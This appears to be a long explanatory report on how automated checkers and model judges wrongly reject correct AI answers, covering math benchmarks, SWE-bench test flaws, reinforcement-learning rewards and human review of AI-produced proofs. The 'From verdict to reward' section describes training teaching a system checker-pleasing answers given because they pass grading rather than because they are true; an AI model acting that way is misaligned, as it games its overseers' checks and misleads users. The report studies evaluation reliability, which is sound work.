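# When a weaker checker rejects an AI system's correct claims

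## What does it mean for a correct claim to lie beyond its checker?

AI developers seldom grade a system's work by hand. Instead, a program compares the answer with a stored one, a test suite runs the code, or another model reads the solution and grades it. These grades determine how a system ranks on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and in much of today's training they also determine what the system learns. Both uses depend on accurate grading, but sometimes the grader marks a correct answer wrong because it does not recognise the answer, has it recorded as false, or cannot follow it.

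*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. A problem from a Chinese olympiad selection test is to find the smallest possible sum of $\min(a_i, 2i-1)$, where $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the numbers 1 to $n$ in any order. The stored answer is itself a sum, $\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(n+1-i,\, 2i-1)$. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, simplified this to $\lceil n(n+1)/3 \rceil$, which is $n(n+1)/3$ rounded up. Two mathematicians, assisted by a panel of language models, later proved that the expressions are equal. For $n = 4$, for example, the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 rounded up is also 7. Omni-Judge, an inexpensive model that the benchmark's makers trained to grade these answers, had marked GPT-5 wrong, citing the rounding function, which the stored answer lacks. GPT-5 mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5, had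 accepted the same answer.

A *claim* is anything a system puts forward as correct, such as a final answer, a proof, a bug fix or a finding about the world. The *checker* is whatever issues the verdict on it: a person, an answer key, a test suite, a program or a model. A *judge* is a checker that reads and weighs the reasoning and does not only compare or run the answer. (Omni-Judge, despite its name, barely qualifies, since its makers trained it to compare final answers.) Many checkers rely on a *reference answer*, the stored answer with which they compare the system's, and a reference answer can itself be wrong or incomplete. Truth and verdict combine in four ways:

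| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is correct** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Claim is incorrect** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, call a false rejection a false negative and a false acceptance a false positive. They add that defining "correct" involves a choice. Anyone who cares about valid reasoning will count it as a false acceptance when a checker accepts a right answer reached through faulty steps.

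Every checker has an *evaluation ceiling*, a level of difficulty or novelty above which it no longer reliably distinguishes correct claims from incorrect ones. Whether a claim lies beyond its checker therefore depends on both the claim and the checker. For example, GPT-5's formula was above Omni-Judge's ceiling but below GPT-5 mini's. Establishing that a rejection was false also requires a better checker, in this case two mathematicians.

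A checker can be weaker than a system and still be able to check its claims. Anyone who can multiply can confirm a factorisation that took a supercomputer to find. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. The share of steps that each model checked correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. They conclude that checkers may not need to be as powerful as the systems they check. But a model that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps it had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

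Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, looked for the ceiling more directly. They used 15 models as solvers and as judges, and gave the judges no reference answers. As problems got harder, the judges recognised fewer of the correct solutions; Gupta and Joshi cite a false rejection rate of 49.0% in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The detection of wrong solutions depended on the strength of the solver, while difficulty had no consistent effect. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by a weak model but only 17% of those by a strong one, whose mistakes were more coherent. Most of these models are old and newer ones surely have higher ceilings, but the pattern persisted in the reasoning models and the larger model that Zhou and colleagues added.

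### Three causes of false rejection

In the opening case, the checker had the correct answer as a reference but failed to recognise it in an unfamiliar form. This can happen even with very simple mathematics. Omni-Judge also rejected $(3+\sqrt{93})/6$ where the reference answer was $1/2 + \sqrt{93}/6$. Ballon and colleagues examined 100 of GPT-5's answers on which Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong on 86 of them, and in 75 of those it had misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. A better matching program or a more competent model fixes many of these errors.

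A more capable checker does not fix a wrong reference answer. Another problem in the same benchmark asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ such that $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The answer key lists four pairs. GPT-5 correctly gave an infinite family, all the pairs with $m^2 + n^2 = 5(mn-1)$. For example, $(9, 2)$ is not in the key, but $9^2 + 2^2 = 85 = 5 \cdot 17$, and $9 \cdot 2 - 1 = 17$. GPT-5 mini, a more capable checker than Omni-Judge, rejected the answer because it had been instructed to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for bad reasons.

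A grading model's stored knowledge can also contain the wrong answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how far stored knowledge interferes with grading. They replaced reference answers with false ones and asked thirteen models to grade strictly by the reference supplied, so an answer that matched the false reference should have passed. When references on science questions were swapped at random, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Across the models, the loss was particularly severe when the answer matched the reference and both contradicted the model's stored knowledge. The loss almost disappeared when the substitute reference was the model's own answer. GPT-5 was far less affected, falling from 97.6% to 95.3%. The substitute references in this test were false, but the same interference would cause grading errors whenever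 a correct reference is newer than the model's knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues noticed that their judges, when given no reference answer, tended to solve the problem themselves and compare. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) turned this habit into a method by having the judge answer first and grade against its own answer. Grading improved when the judge's answer was right and got worse when it was wrong.

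In the remaining case, the judge has no rival answer and has found no error, but cannot follow the argument well enough to confirm it. If it must say yes or no, its answer depends on its default. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies checkers whose default is no. Such a checker reads an argument step by step and, on most problems, must never accept a faulty one, though it may reject valid ones. When the learner picks the checker from a finite collection $H$ of candidates, the number of training examples needed depends on which valid arguments the checker must accept. If it need only accept a few designated "gold standard" arguments per problem, the number grows with $\log |H|$. If it must accept most of a large set of correct arguments, and the learner sees only one of them at random for each problem, the number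 can grow with $|H|$. For a million candidates, that is roughly 14 versus a million, before constants. This is a worst case, and collections with more structure need fewer examples, but it suggests why a cautious checker that recognises only the textbook argument may need far fewer training examples than one that also recognises the other valid arguments.

### The claims most exposed

Novel proofs are vulnerable to being wrongly rejected because nobody has a reference answer for them. They can be judged only by their argument, which many automated checkers ignore. Ballon and colleagues show GPT-5 answering a Putnam competition problem with "True" and a proof; Omni-Judge compared "True" with the stored phrase "Proven: such a circle S exists" and marked it wrong. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by having the system write its proof in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks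 every inference. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an early success with this approach on a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. Lean could check the proof, but it could not determine which problem Erdős had meant, and the wording on the website that collects his problems was vague. Lean also could not determine whether someone had already published a solution, so a forum participant searched the literature and found none.

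An unusual strategy reaches its goal by a route the checker does not expect. The route hardly matters when the checker can run the strategy to the end, as with a program or a game. A checker that has to rate a strategy in advance can only compare it with strategies known to work, which makes it similar to the gold-standard checker of Balcan and colleagues.

Findings that contradict the consensus conflict with a checker's stored beliefs, probably its firmest ones. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, most models did worst on the science questions, which concern precise, stable facts that models have absorbed thoroughly. A true result that overturned such a fact would look to such a checker much like the false references in the experiment.

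### When rejecting a surprising claim is reasonable

Most surprising claims are wrong, so a checker is usually right to doubt them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and formal verification of every solution. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, solved two, and the other four systems solved none. If Astra had claimed a proof for every problem, 97% of its claims would have been false. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an earlier screening of 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. Of the 13 it classed as addressed, five had seemingly new solutions by AI and eight already had solutions in the literature. Published claims also call for some caution. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which collects papers that report AI-assisted solutions to open problems, warns that some may later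 prove mistaken.

If a checker reviews 1,000 claims that contradict the consensus, 20 of them true, and accepts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, it accepts 18 of the 20 true claims and 98 of the 980 false ones. Only 15.5% of the 116 claims it accepts are true. It gets 900 verdicts right (18 acceptances and 882 rejections), or 90%. A checker that rejects every claim without reading it gets 980 right, or 98%, but it rejects all 20 true claims.

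Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, thus hides the loss of correct claims and ranks the judge below a rule that rejects everything. The judge would be more accurate than that rule only if it accepted fewer than 18 of the false claims, about 1.8% of them. Youden's index (J) is better at exposing the rule's failure. It is the share of correct claims a checker accepts minus the share of false claims it accepts, so the judge scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rejecting everything scores 0.

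J doesn't account for how much each kind of error matters. The judge accepts 18 of the 20 true claims but also 98 false ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting one true claim does more good than about 5.4 false acceptances do harm. A laboratory that can test claims easily should use the judge, since testing the 116 accepted claims would identify those 18 true ones. A hospital that had to act on every accepted claim should probably not use it.

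The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, faced a version of this problem with security reports. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and threatened to ban people who wasted its time with bad ones. Yet its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Rejecting every AI-assisted report would have saved the maintainers a lot of reading but left those flaws in place.

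### From verdict to reward

A benchmark only records a false rejection, but in training the rejection changes how the system answers. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever earns reward, turns the checker's verdict into a number, usually 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. In a common version, the system writes a group of answers to the same question, the checker marks each, and the training algorithm makes answers with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. The algorithm compares only the rewards, so it treats a correct answer marked 0 exactly like a wrong one. If the checker rejects the whole group, the rewards are all the same and the system learns nothing from them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that brittle matching rules in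 mathematical training deprive systems of learning signal by scoring many valid answers as incorrect. If the checker accepts another answer in the group, training makes that answer more likely. The system can then learn to give a *checker-pleasing answer*, one it gives because the checker will accept it, whether or not it is the system's best estimate of the truth. When Omni-Judge checks the permutation problem, this is the unsimplified sum, which is at least correct. In the divisibility problem, a checker that follows the incomplete key would reward the list of four pairs, which is false.

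## How often do automated checkers reject correct answers?

Published estimates of how often automated checkers reject correct answers range from under 1% to almost 80%, so an overall average would mean little. The rate depends on what limits the checker. Programs that match answers by rule don't try to solve the problem, and they are limited by the notation they can recognize.

### Matching answers by rule

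A rule-based matcher extracts the final answer from a response, converts it and the reference answer into a standard form, and checks whether they are equal. Matchers are fast and use little compute, and developers have relied on them for most reinforcement learning on mathematics. But someone has to write a rule for every kind of equivalence. One matcher rejected 45° where the reference answer was $\pi/4$. It also rejected $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ where the reference was the equivalent $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose 4 things from $n$.

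Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured how often automated checkers reject correct answers. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets and collected 8,000 answers by several models. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference. Two people then independently labelled 200 of the answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.933, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the false rejection rates of three widely used matchers on each training set, for answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025.

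| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% |

Huang and colleagues give a headline figure of 14%, but that is the average of the Verl row alone. The average across all twelve cells is 9.5%. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of several matchers, done partly by hand, in which the Verl matcher made more errors of both kinds. Skywork's developers used Math-Verify instead, but warned that it can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

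At least 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, so an acceptance can be trusted, but a rejection is weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues ran a random guesser as a baseline on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and 17% of its picks were correct, so roughly one in six of the rejected answers must have been right.

These conditions favour a matcher, because the answers are short and the makers of most of the training sets had selected questions that rules could check. Matchers do much worse in other subjects. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports a test on 50,000 answers from many fields that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, had deemed correct. A matcher built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them. It did worst on lists and on answers in words, and it also had trouble with multiple-choice questions when a response gave an option's text instead of its letter. If Gemini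 accepted some wrong answers, the true rate at which the matcher rejected correct ones is lower than 77.8%. A small model trained for this kind of grading accepted 78.7% of the answers, though two models can be lenient in the same way.

Matchers may reject more correct answers when the problems are harder, but benchmark scores from Huang and colleagues suggest that the form of the answer matters more. All three matchers did worst on Skywork-OR1, one of the harder sets. They also rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex questions that only the strong models can solve. For the benchmark scores, the researchers graded a small trained model twice, once with a rule-based script and once with GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, a hard competition whose answers are all whole numbers, the model scored 15.3% both times.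 On Minerva Math, which was much easier for the model, it scored 37.5% with the script and 53.3% with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o was right, the script rejected about 30% of the correct answers on the easier benchmark and practically none on the harder one.

### When the test or the answer key is wrong

A test suite runs the code and checks the results, so differences in notation don't matter. It rejects correct code when it tests for something the task description didn't specify, such as a particular function name or the wording of an error message. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bugs and feature requests from real open-source programs, contains many such tests. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its problems and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing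 on*.

That percentage applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models often failed and where one would expect to find bad tests. About 82 problems have flawed tests, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the rest of the benchmark may contain more. A flawed test doesn't necessarily reject every correct solution. If all of these did, a flawless programmer who had never seen the tests could score at most 83.6% without guessing the unstated requirements. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This separate defect raises scores, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that an equally good independent solution would fail.

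Epoch AI, a research organisation, also had to correct FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The corrected version, published in June 2026 and described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. This isn't a false rejection rate either, because an error may make a problem ambiguous or unsolvable without causing the checker to reject a correct answer, and a wrong reference answer may go unnoticed until a system solves the problem correctly.

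The cleaning of Omni-MATH, the olympiad benchmark that includes the permutation problem, shows in more detail what can go wrong. A mathematician working with Ballon and colleagues read all 4,428 problems twice. The team edited 647 of them (14.6%), sometimes to restore missing information, and tagged another group of 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for comparison with a stored answer. These included 115 requests for a proof, 61 problems with an image and 54 requests for an estimate.

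Both of the study's judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, handled the tagged problems badly. On 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 replied that it could not answer without the missing figure or table, and the researchers confirmed by hand that it was right. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. One estimation problem was to estimate how many whole numbers up to a million are "almost-square", a property defined in the problem. GPT-5 estimated 143,498, and the exact count is 130,348. This estimate earns 18.44 of 25 points under the contest's scoring rule, but Omni-Judge compared the two numbers and marked it wrong. Both judges often rejected good estimates in this way. A more capable judge helps little here if it is still told to compare the answer with the key.

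### Model judges that have an answer key

Removing the tagged problems left 4,181. Ballon and colleagues had five leading models from 2025 solve them and had both judges grade every answer. The gaps in the table are Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points, so a negative gap means Omni-Judge was stricter overall.

| System | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Gap on easiest quarter | Gap on hardest quarter |
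|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third when Omni-Judge graded the answers and first when GPT-5 mini did. If GPT-5 mini's grades were correct, Omni-Judge rejected at least 12% of Gemini's correct answers to the hardest problems.

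Two mathematicians examined a random 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed, to find out which judge was right. In 14 cases the benchmark was at fault, with a wrong or incomplete reference answer in 11 and an ill-posed problem in 3. Of the 84 cases left after excluding these and two others, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81, which is the 96.4% that Ballon and colleagues report.

The 96.4% figure covers only disagreements, which made up 8% of GPT-5's answers, and it counts errors in both directions, so it is not a false rejection rate. Based on the scores in the table, GPT-5 mini accepted about 44 more of GPT-5's answers than Omni-Judge did. With 338 disagreements in total, Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. The 191 are about 5% of the answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, so Omni-Judge's false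 rejection rate on GPT-5's answers was probably around 5%, similar to Math-Verify's on the easier mathematical sets. Omni-Judge also accepted many wrong answers, which Math-Verify hardly ever does.

GPT-5 got nearly the same score from two judges that disagreed on hundreds of its answers because false rejections and false acceptances mostly cancelled out. For the same reason, the gaps in the table don't reliably show how false rejection changes with difficulty. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, the gap widens steadily from the easiest quarter of problems to the hardest, as one would expect if Omni-Judge rejected more correct answers to hard problems. For GPT-5 and Kimi, the gap shrinks and then changes sign, so Omni-Judge was the more lenient judge on the hardest problems. It may have rejected more of their correct answers there too, but falsely accepted even more wrong ones. The mathematicians'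 sample isn't enough to settle this because it contains only GPT-5's answers.

The gap between the judges also varied by subject. For four of the five systems, the judges differed most on calculus, by 5.4 to 11.7 points, and on average they differed much less on geometry. Calculus answers are often expressions that can be written in many ways, which again suggests that the form of an answer contributes to the gap. Omni-Judge could write at most 300 tokens (roughly 200 words) per verdict, which leaves little room to check whether two complicated expressions are equal.

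GPT-5 mini was wrong in only 12 of the 100 sampled cases. Nine of those errors came from defects in the benchmark, such as the incomplete list of pairs in the divisibility problem, and only one was a failure to recognise an equivalence. But the sample understates the harm from faulty reference answers. When both judges follow a faulty reference and reject the same correct answer, they agree, so the mathematicians never see the case. Ballon and colleagues did not check the reference answers systematically, partly because the correct answer is not always available for the hardest problems.

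### Judges without an answer key

A judge with an answer key doesn't need to know for itself whether an answer is right. New results have no answer key, so experiments that withhold the key are closer to checking a new claim, when the checker doesn't already know whether it is true.

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest such experiment discussed here, using 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Fifteen models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) each wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it. Each model then judged a selection of solutions from all 15 models, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones where possible. False rejections rose with difficulty in all three fields and across model families.

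The survey by Gupta and Joshi found that 49.0% of correct solutions were rejected in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. GPT-4o rejected a solution with the correct answer to one problem that the 15 models solved only 7.5% of the time. In this problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same colour, and he must pick one of those two, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3.

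A judge can do worse than chance on hard questions with few answer options. Suppose a question has three options, A is correct, and the judge wrongly believes B. If it accepts only solutions that agree with its own answer, it rejects every solution that gives A or C and accepts every solution that gives B. When wrong solutions are split evenly between B and C, the judge accepts none of the correct solutions and half of the incorrect ones. Its Youden's index is then −0.5, while a coin toss would score 0. Zhou and colleagues explain their judges' below-chance scores on hard reasoning questions with few options this way. The effect is small on questions with ten options or open answers, because two wrong answers rarely match.

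On problems of medium difficulty, judges' grading improved almost linearly with their ability to solve problems. On hard problems, the improvement soon tapered off. In mathematics, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected levelled off at about 65% (a Youden's index of 0.3), and in the other two fields it barely improved. GPT-4o was among the strongest judges tested, and a much stronger model that can solve the hard problems might well grade them better.

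Huang and colleagues found that matchers reject more correct answers from stronger models, but Zhou and colleagues found that judges were slightly more likely to accept a correct solution when a stronger model had written it. The results differ because Zhou and colleagues limited this comparison to problems that every solver had answered correctly at least once, while the stronger models in the other study also answered questions that the weaker ones could not. Stronger models therefore seem to have more correct answers rejected because they can solve problems that are harder to grade, not because of how they write.

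There are two reasons to treat the 49.0% with caution. First, Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. Weak models sometimes reach the right answer by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions, and lucky answers probably make up a larger share of the correct ones when the problems are hard. If a judge rightly rejects such a solution for its bad reasoning, the experiment still counts this as a false rejection. Second, the same 15 models determined which problems were hard and judged the solutions, so the hardest quarter consists of problems that most of the judges could not solve. The rate therefore describes judges working near or beyond the limit of their ability, and a stronger judge would reach its limit on different problems.

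### How much of the error is formatting?

For mathematical answers with a reliable key, a second checker can prevent most false rejections. Huang and colleagues gave the answers that Math-Verify had rejected to a model trained to compare answers, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was tiny by current standards. The false rejection rate fell from 12.3% to 2.4% on Skywork-OR1, from 6.5% to 1.3% on DeepScaleR, and from just under 5% to below 1% on the other two sets. The small model therefore recovered at least four fifths of the wrongly rejected answers, and it is very unlikely to have done so by knowing more mathematics. False acceptances increased slightly. On Skywork-OR1, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 98.8% to 98.0%.

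Formatting and ability are harder to separate in Omni-Judge's errors. Most were misjudged equivalences, but these ranged from a rearranged fraction, which needs only school algebra, to the permutation formula, which took experts to verify. GPT-5 mini got both right and misjudged equivalence only once in the sample. A competent judge therefore seems to avoid nearly all errors of this type, and most of the remaining errors come from the answer key.

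When judges have no answer key, formatting explains very few false rejections. The judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiment rejected almost no correct solutions to easy problems, although these came from the same models and mostly in the same formats as the solutions to hard ones. The higher rate of false rejections on hard problems must come mainly from the difficulty of the problems and, to some unknown extent, from lucky answers with bad reasoning. Of these false rejections, 39.1% involved the judge's own mistakes in solving the problem. In others, the judge may have been unable to follow a valid argument, but the experiment did not count those cases separately.

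The low rates from mathematics with an answer key are therefore a poor guide to how a checker would treat a new proof or an unexpected finding. The hardest quarter in the experiment without a key is a closer comparison, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Ballon and colleagues tested a judge from 2026. Current judges can surely handle many of the problems that GPT-4o failed on, but current systems also produce harder claims to judge, so the false rejection rate for today's best judges and systems could be higher or lower than 49%.

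## How have human experts treated correct proofs, strategies and findings they could not yet judge?

Mathematicians, Go players and doctors had to judge claims beyond their knowledge long before AI models did. In the best-known cases, experts rejected claims outright less often than popular accounts suggest. More often, they ran out of time or waited for evidence that did not exist yet.

### Proofs: from one referee panel to 722 manuscripts

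In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of the space, or about 74%. The American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. His student Samuel Ferguson did part of the work. The proof reduced the problem to a very large but finite set of cases, which computers checked. Hales submitted about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of code and data to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

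The journal appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years he reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. They had found no fatal error in the calculations but could not rule one out, so they in effect withheld their verdict on that part. Robert MacPherson, the editor, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The *Annals* published the proof anyway, in 2005.

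Hales had meanwhile started a project to rewrite the proof for proof assistants, which are programs like Lean. The project finished in August 2014, and he and 21 co-authors described the result in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). One part of the calculation took about 5,000 processor-hours. Hales and several colleagues had published a list of errata in the original proof in 2010, so the referees had some reason for their remaining doubt, although the theorem held.

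Fejes Tóth had also reviewed an earlier attempt, which Wu-Yi Hsiang published in 1993. He concluded that it did not prove the conjecture because many of its key statements lacked acceptable proofs, and other specialists agreed. Given what he could check, he seems to have been right both to reject Hsiang's incomplete proof and to withhold full certification from the later one, which was correct.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). An unreleased model had produced them after attempting about 4,000 problems, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. By late November about 42% of the main results had a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to figures from OpenAI's repository reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos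 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and that the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, and some of these revisions repaired proofs or corrected claims. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* says that all three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

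Other mistakes were less serious. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking program he helps to develop, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI manuscripts. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. These eleven manuscripts don't establish an error rate for all 722, but they suggest that "correct" and "incorrect" are too coarse for many long proofs, since a referee could justifiably reject the text of a proof whose theorem is true.

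The manuscript most clearly accepted so far claims to prove that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that have long obstructed theorems about prime numbers. Mathematicians began working on it within weeks. Banks (2026) devoted a paper to it, *On the OpenAI proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist*. The references in *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau--Siegel zeros* (2026) also include a sketch of the proof by Terence Tao, a simpler proof by Kerr and one by van Dijk that uses a determinant. A simpler proof is stronger evidence than a favourable referee report, because the mathematician who finds it no longer has to rely on the original.

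Another manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's manuscript claims only that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and a second manuscript gives the weaker bound of 11/12. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human would have won a Fields Medal for such a result. On 22 October Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques had contributed to the work, said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct. He and others were still reviewing it, according to kwnorton in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*.

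Some mathematicians used the claim before anyone had settled it. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) takes the 7/8 result as a stated hypothesis without examining its proof. If the hypothesis holds, the upper bound on a constant related to the zeros falls from 0.2 to 0.13963. The theorem remains valid even if the hypothesis fails, but it would then have no use.

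On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the verified code also covers the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

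A zero with real part 1/2 cannot have a real part above 7/8, so the new proof establishes OpenAI's weaker claim for all these functions. It also rules out Landau–Siegel zeros. Both conclusions hold whether or not the arguments in OpenAI's manuscripts are sound. Anyone who had rejected those conclusions in October would have been wrong, though a referee could still have been right that one of the arguments had a gap.

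Certification took a day, whereas referees spent four years on the proof of Kepler's conjecture without reaching a firm conclusion. Mathematicians still have to understand the new proof, which will probably take months, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They are also still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

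Most of OpenAI's manuscripts have received much less attention. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of 38 of the 372 families, lists headline proofs that it did not independently check, including results on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers and on a case of the Hodge conjecture. Some manuscripts also rely on other unverified ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in number theory, his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

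Some experts came close to rejecting manuscripts because they could not read them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away as unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released earlier in the year, called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Yet Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. If he is right, readers who reacted as Bauerschmidt describes would delete some correct proofs partly because of who sent them.

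A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code represents a solution. A mathematician could therefore reject the paper's argument without contradicting the machine check.

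### Strategies: move 37 and the chess concepts

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players traditionally avoided this so early in the game because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. Cade Metz's *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (2016) reports that one commentator, a professional of the highest rank, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated the chance that a human would choose the move at about 1 in 10,000.

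AlphaGo won the game and later the match, 4–1, and professionals came to admire move 37. The commentators' doubts did no harm because AlphaGo did not need their approval to play the move. If a professional had needed to approve AlphaGo's suggestions first, move 37 might never have been played.

The victory is better evidence for AlphaGo's strength than for this move, since a player can win despite a bad move. In the fourth game, AlphaGo replied badly to an ingenious move by Lee. Its estimated chance of winning was still about 70% when it made that reply, on move 79, and collapsed only around move 87. Commentators thought several of its next moves were blunders, and they were right. A spectator who had learned from the second game to trust every strange move would have been wrong about these.

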